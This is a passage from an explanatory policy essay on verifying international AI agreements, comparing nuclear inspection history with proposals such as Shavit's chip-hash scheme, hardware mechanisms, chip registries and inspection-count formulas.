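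Libya's cooperation also stopped quickly once the United States and Britain said they were satisfied. With sanctions lifted and oil sales resumed, Libya had little reason to keep answering questions. The IAEA eventually reached its broader conclusion that Libya had no undeclared nuclear material, but anyone who uses sanctions to bargain for access should probably get answers to the difficult questions before lifting them.

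The largest quantity of nuclear material also stayed in Libya. Between 1978 and 1981 Libya had imported uranium concentrate containing 1,587 tonnes of uranium, in 6,367 containers, and stored it at Sabha. In March 2023 the IAEA told its member states that ten drums, containing about 2.5 tonnes of natural uranium, had gone missing from a Libyan site outside the government's control. Forces in eastern Libya said within days that they had found the drums nearby. The amounts match the old imports, which averaged a quarter of a tonne of uranium per container. Ten drums would contain about 18 kilograms of U-235, a third of what Cochran allows for one South African bomb. The loss posed little danger because extracting the U-235 would require a working enrichment plant, and Libya's centrifuges were gone.

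### Who would inspect a data centre

An agreement between the United States and China could copy ABACC and let each side inspect the other. Such inspectors would have the skill to find violations and a motive to do so. Marzo says of ABACC's inspectors that missing a diversion would be very bad for their own country. But an engineer with the skill to tell what an AI cluster is doing can also learn how a competitor trains its models. Brazil could cover its centrifuges and still let inspectors weigh the uranium. An AI developer would find it harder to protect its secrets this way, because its secret code and data are also much of the evidence that inspectors would need.

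Inspectors from an international body would have less reason to steal secrets, but more governments would have to trust them. IAEA staff come from many countries and have no security clearance, which is why the Libyan drawings went to two engineers whom nuclear-armed states had already vetted. An AI inspectorate would probably need a similar small group, and the other members would have to trust its findings.

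In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues take no side on whether to create an international body, though they think institutions are most useful when three or more states have to cooperate. They put more weight on where the checking happens, and propose a data centre that both sides inspect and guard, in a third country or under an international institution. Nothing would enter or leave unless both sides agreed. A developer's files would go there for checking, and each side might keep the right to wipe every memory device there if the other tried to seize the building.

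States could also move chips there to train and run models. A government that left the agreement would then lose those chips, which would make its promise more credible. The host could seize the building, but that risk exists in any country. Security is a more immediate obstacle, because Harack and colleagues know of no public solution that would protect such a site from the most capable states. They call the feasibility of a secure site a major crux for AI verification.

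### Yes or no, without the data

Nuclear inspectors have faced this conflict over secrets before. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the IAEA to verify that the two countries were removing material from their weapons programmes. Some of this material would still have the shape and mass of weapon parts, so an ordinary measurement could reveal a weapon's design.

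Their solution was the information barrier. An instrument measures the radiation from a closed container, and a computer inside the equipment compares the result with agreed limits, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. The inspector sees only a green or red light, not the measurement. The inspector needs to know that the host hasn't rigged the equipment to show green, and the host that it doesn't reveal the measurement.

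The three parties built and tested such devices and declared the programme a success in 2002, but they never reached an agreement or used the equipment. Kelley explains that Russia and the United States might have tolerated the remaining loopholes between themselves, but thought it too risky to expose designs to inspectors from states without nuclear weapons. It probably didn't help that Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin, the presidents when the work began, had left office.

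Harack and colleagues propose a version for AI that uses confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data hidden even from the machine's operator. Both sides read the checking program before it runs. The developer supplies its files, the verifier supplies its tests, and each learns only whether the files passed. If a program can't make the necessary judgments, a human assessor could look at agreed parts of the data and send out a single bit, yes or no, for each one.

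A thousand such judgments would reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a model with 500 billion 16-bit weights takes up 8 trillion. The assessor is harder to control, because nobody can wipe a person's memory. Harack and colleagues suggest banning assessors from jobs at AI companies for some years or, in extreme cases, having them live at isolated sites, though they admit that isolation looks unworkable in most situations. Inspectors also cannot use an information barrier to confirm that a declaration is complete, because the barrier checks only the files or containers that the prover presents.

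### Gathering the chips

The proposal most similar to the removal of Libya's equipment would move some chips but leave them in use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for MIRI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thirtieth of the 90-day run in the earlier example. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be kept at a declared and monitored site.

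Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, list them and bring them in. After that they would update the list at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, to prevent anyone from passing off working chips as waste. Large data centres could stay where they are. The owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into a bigger centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

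The authors chose 16 chips because so few would need about two years to reach the banned level. But they say that clusters of 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, that they are unsure about 1,000, and that fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. On their assumptions about speed, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. The 16-chip rule is therefore far stricter than inspectors could enforce by searching for buildings, so it would depend heavily on sales records and informers.

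Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement as a whole would have drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI capabilities, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and financial markets would lose money, inspections might leak sensitive information, and governments could abuse the new controls for authoritarian ends. They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence could end in human extinction. A reader who thinks that risk is much lower will find the agreement hard to justify.

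Removing its centrifuges was a comparatively small sacrifice for Libya, because it had little other use for them and got sanctions lifted in return. AI chips are more like the furnaces in the missile factories, which had other uses and stayed in place. Shipping the chips abroad or destroying them would stop permitted work as well as banned work. Keeping them at monitored sites would avoid most of that loss, although owners would still have to pay for moving them and accept inspections and limits on what they could run.

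Keeping the chips means other countries would get less warning of a violation. If Libya had changed its mind in 2005, it would have had to find new suppliers and buy its centrifuges again. A state that expelled the inspectors from its data centres would still have the chips and could start a banned run almost at once. Scher and colleagues estimate that scrapping the chips and the factories that make them might delay such a run by a decade or more, but they chose the milder rule so that people could keep using existing AI. Gathering the chips also makes them easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. Scher and colleagues count that as an advantage, but a government deciding whether to sign may see it as a reason to refuse.

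## Detecting a banned training run: Shavit's proposal and chip hardware

A verifier who knows where all of a developer's chips are and can visit them still has to find out what the chips have been doing. Inspectors at an enrichment plant can wipe a surface and pick up particles from months earlier, but a chip that finishes a banned training run and goes back to serving customers normally keeps no trace of the run. Shavit's 2023 design would make chips keep a trace of such runs.

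### A record of the weights

The record consists of hashes. A hash is a short digital fingerprint of a file. Anyone who has the file can recompute the hash, any change to the file changes it, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. Shavit's procedure runs as follows:

1. At random times, a chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the chip and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's storage. The firmware keeps a hash of the weights where the developer cannot alter it.
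2. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run: the data in the order the model saw it, the settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of all the weights. The verifier receives only hashes of the transcript.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from the register, check their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. A developer who doesn't want inspectors in the building can send the chips to a neutral site.
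4. For each hash, the developer identifies the matching transcript. Using a small cluster that both sides trust, they test whether that training would have produced the saved weights.
5. If the transcript passes, the verifier checks it against the rule, which might concern total compute, the type of data or the finished model's test scores.

The times have to be random because a developer who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. A large model is spread across many chips, so each chip saves only its own part of the weights. But even one part contains millions or billions of numbers that depend on the whole training run. It should be very hard to invent a record of permitted training that ends in exactly those numbers.

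### Testing the transcript

Shavit considers it unworkable to verify a training run by repeating all of it. This would take as much compute as the original run, and the developer would have to hand over its data and model. An honest developer could also fail the test, because small hardware errors make two otherwise identical runs diverge. A dishonest developer might pass by submitting a false transcript that ends in the right weights. In the crudest case, the developer would claim that the saved weights were just the random starting point, before any training.

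Shavit builds on proof-of-learning, a method that Hengrui Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for establishing who trained a model. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, reruns only the training between them, and accepts the training transcript if each result is close enough to the second checkpoint in its pair. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the verifier reruns ten, the test uses about 1 percent of the original compute.

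Other researchers have since made false transcripts pass this test. Verification is harder still in Shavit's version, because the developer knows the true history and might spend more on disguising it than the original run cost. It would help to require the developer to generate the starting weights from a short random seed that the verifier can check, which makes it hard to pass off one long run as several short ones. It would also help to require the developer to log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when nobody knows which weights the chips will save. The verifier can also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does.

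Shavit left a secure and efficient test as an open problem. It was still open two years later, when *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) listed how to detect data and code designed to fool partial re-runs as an unsolved research problem.

The other large gap is that AI chips also do work such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily tell from training. Until someone finds an easy way to do this, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer lets the verifier monitor. This exception is serious because a developer who wanted to cheat would try to train on the exempt chips.

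### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors need to find only one chip that took part in the banned run and saved its weights. Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tm)))] × Tm/T

- s is the number of chips inspected in each inspection period.
- p is the desired probability of catching the run.
- H is the size of run, in FLOP, above which the rule applies.
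- a is the FLOP one chip can perform in a day.
- T is the length of the run in days.
- C is the number of chips the developer owns.
- f is the average number of times a day that a chip saves its weights.
- Tm is the length of an inspection period in days.

H/(aT) is the smallest number of chips that could finish the run in T days, so dividing it by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The term 1 − e^(−f·Tm) is the chance that the chip saved its weights at least once during the period.

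Shavit's title refers to Chinchilla, a 2022 language model that took 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP to train. Suppose a developer with 100,000 H100 chips (a = 8.64 × 10¹⁹) trains a model of that size in 30 days, the chips save their weights every ten days on average, and the verifier inspects monthly and wants a 90 percent chance of success:

chips needed for the run = 5.76 × 10²³ / (8.64 × 10¹⁹ × 30) ≈ 222

chance that one inspection finds evidence = 222/100,000 × (1 − e⁻³) ≈ 0.0021

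s ≥ ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.0021) ≈ 1,090 chips a month, or about 13,300 a year

Larger runs are much easier to catch. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 30 days needs at least 193,000 chips. That is almost 2 percent of a stock of 10 million, so the verifier needs only about 125 inspections a month, or 1,500 a year. The formula assumes that chips work at full speed. At a more realistic 40 percent, the run would need two and a half times as many chips and be even easier to find.

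These figures apply to runs that reach 2H, twice the limit. Weights saved before a run crosses H don't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there, so the calculation counts only weights saved between H and 2H. A verifier who wants to catch runs at the limit can use H/2 in the formula instead, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

Shavit also estimated the staff needed to police runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, a 90 percent chance of detection within 30 days would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that means 232 inspectors, compared with the IAEA's 280 in 2021. The figure of 1,000 is a guess, though four or five chips per working day seems manageable if owners bring them to a central site. The estimate leaves out the staff who would test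 transcripts. The stock of chips has also grown. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, which would raise the number of inspectors to about 470. They would still cost little compared with what governments spend on arms control.

### Hardware that reports or restricts use

Shavit's scheme needs firmware that the developer cannot secretly replace. Such firmware is one example of a hardware-enabled mechanism, a feature built into or attached to a chip that reports or restricts how people use the chip.

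The most mature hardware mechanism is remote attestation, in which a chip uses a secret key to sign a statement of what software it is running. If the key is safe, the statement proves that a genuine chip ran a particular program. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips already support this as part of confidential computing. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit OpenMined inspected each other's code and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Companies built the technology for commercial customers. Harack thinks it is probably good enough for commercial models but might not survive a determined attack by the United States or China. Shavit likewise assumes that a chip's security might not survive an attacker with unlimited physical access, which is why the scheme includes inspections. Most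 physical attacks damage a chip in ways that are very hard to hide.

A usage licence would give a chip an allowance of computing work. The chip would count down as it worked and stop at zero unless it received a new signed licence. This would prove how much the chip had computed, but not for what purpose. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) describes a design by James Petrie that puts 10,000 small security blocks on each chip, using less than 1 percent of an H100's transistors. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, but each one is exposed on the chip's surface. H100s already have counters that track operations, though Nvidia meant them for debugging and the chips' owners can access them through the firmware. Licences would also give whoever issues them the power to switch off other people's chips. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve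 any shutdown.

Limiting the links between chips would hinder large training runs while still allowing inference. In ordinary large-scale training, chips constantly exchange huge numerical updates, whereas a chatbot's questions and answers are short pieces of text. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give the example of 128 chips with fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else. These chips could serve customers but could not efficiently join a larger training run. Scher and Thiergart think this setup needs only minor changes to existing technology, plus inspectors to check the cables, and the verifier never has to see any code. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, of which five include such limits and three include offline licences.

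Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, or FlexHEGs, are the most ambitious hardware proposal. A second, secure processor would sit beside the AI chip and monitor the instructions and data that pass in and out. It could count operations, save weights for a scheme like Shavit's or control which other chips the AI chip may contact. Its enclosure would destroy the chip if someone tried to open it. In principle, this design could prove compliance with almost any rule about a computation. Ansari objects that the processor is a single point of failure and that nobody has published how much it would slow computation.

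In April 2026 Ansari classed both licences and FlexHEGs as plausible ideas without working prototypes. Scher and Thiergart had estimated in 2024 that one version of a FlexHEG could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips. Ansari cites a slower estimate for metering built into the chips, which would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips. If work began in December 2026, enough chips would have it between about 2032 and 2034.

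Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can check the full structure of a leading-edge chip without destroying it, so a government cannot be sure that a rival's verification feature contains no backdoor. They prefer devices outside the chip, such as monitors on network cables, because both sides could build or inspect these using older and simpler chip technology. They think such devices might take as little as several months to develop. That looks optimistic, because the Trilateral Initiative spent six years on much simpler instruments.

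Ansari argues that governance hardware does not have to be unbreakable, as long as tampering is detectable. That seems right for a scheme with regular inspections. IAEA seals likewise show whether someone has opened a container but do not prevent it.

### Combining methods

Baker and colleagues expect every method to have weak points, so they propose six largely independent layers. One uses security features in the chips. Two use devices outside the chips: taps that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues think each layer could verify compliance on its own if fully developed.

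The sensor layer works much like a material balance. The verifier uses the power readings to estimate how much computing a data centre did. The developer declares the work, and the verifier re-runs a sample to check the declaration. The declared work has to add up to the estimated total. Small percentage errors matter here too. If the estimate for a site with 100,000 chips could be off by 5 percent, the work of 5,000 chips might go unexplained, which is enough to complete the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run from the earlier example in about six months.

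Power readings alone don't reliably show what a chip is doing. Ansari reports that software has distinguished AI training from other work with 95 percent accuracy, using signals such as power and network traffic, but only when nobody was trying to fool it.

Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical problem they identified, but they expect states could get around the hardware layers until research advances substantially. The layers that rely on people are nearly ready, but it is unclear how well they would work in a state that can pick loyal staff. Harack and colleagues similarly rate rules on data-centre computing as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort.

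### Allowing only existing models

A stricter rule might be easier to check. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, chips could go on running existing services such as ChatGPT while inspectors made sure nobody used them for large-scale training. The treaty allows limits on links and chip speed for this purpose, and it requires chips to stay switched off where inspectors still cannot be sure.

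Technical proposals in 2026 have focused on this case. The developer lists its permitted models, and a device records a hash of everything that enters and leaves the cluster. The verifier picks some of the recorded answers at random, re-runs their questions on the permitted model in a secure room, and checks that the answers match. This is simpler than testing a training transcript because each answer has a clear beginning and end.

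If a fraction q of the traffic is false, the chance that n random checks all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. This chance is 5 percent when q ≈ 3/n, so 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic is false, however large the data centre is.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) addresses the recording step and aims to avoid relying on any processor that both sides have to trust. It does not address which work to permit or whether the declared work complies. Even if the recorded traffic is genuine, the chips might also do other work that sends little data out, so the verifier has to account for most of the cluster's computing capacity or memory as well. This brings back the balance problem.

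### Reinforcement learning and training across sites

In 2023 developers spent most of their training compute on pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. They now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well. Generating those attempts is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers, so a verifier who looks only at chip activity could easily confuse the two. Limits on communication links are also less effective, because the attempts are mostly text and take little bandwidth to send. Shavit acknowledged that logging a hash of the data in advance may not work for reinforcement learning, since the model produces the data as it learns.

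A limit on pretraining alone would miss much of the progress in AI capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, with roughly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Pachocki proposed in November 2026 that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea on Anthropic's behalf but notes that loss does not capture reinforcement learning. Shavit's transcripts could in principle cover both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so a rule on total compute would avoid this gap.

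Training spread over several sites is less of a problem for Shavit's proposal than for other schemes, because inspectors sample chips rather than buildings. If several companies might be pooling chips, the verifier can treat all the world's chips as if they had one owner. But methods that let distant sites train together with less communication make limits on communication links less effective and small sites more important. Scher and Thiergart warn that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

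### When the same ability takes less compute

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates that the compute needed for a given ability halves every six to eight months, which is roughly a threefold to fourfold drop each year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates a severalfold drop each year, possibly tenfold or more, but says that changing the statistical assumptions could shift some estimates by almost a factor of ten.

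The trend may have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the evaluation group METR, analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Loss also falls when a company uses more compute, so this is not a direct measure of efficiency. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks efficiency is a very large part of the wider acceleration in AI research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests instead that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once, in which case part of the jump will not repeat.

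Even under the older, slower trend, in which the computing needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a verifier would have to cut H by a factor of 27 in three years to keep that ability out of reach. For the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP run among 10 million chips, inspections would rise from 1,500 a year to about 41,000, which is affordable. Koopmanschap and Barten likewise expect the monitoring of known chips to keep working as the limit falls, though at a higher cost, and expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. At the start of those three years, 5,000 hidden chips would need about six months for the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP run, but by the end fewer than 200 could produce a model of the same ability in that time.
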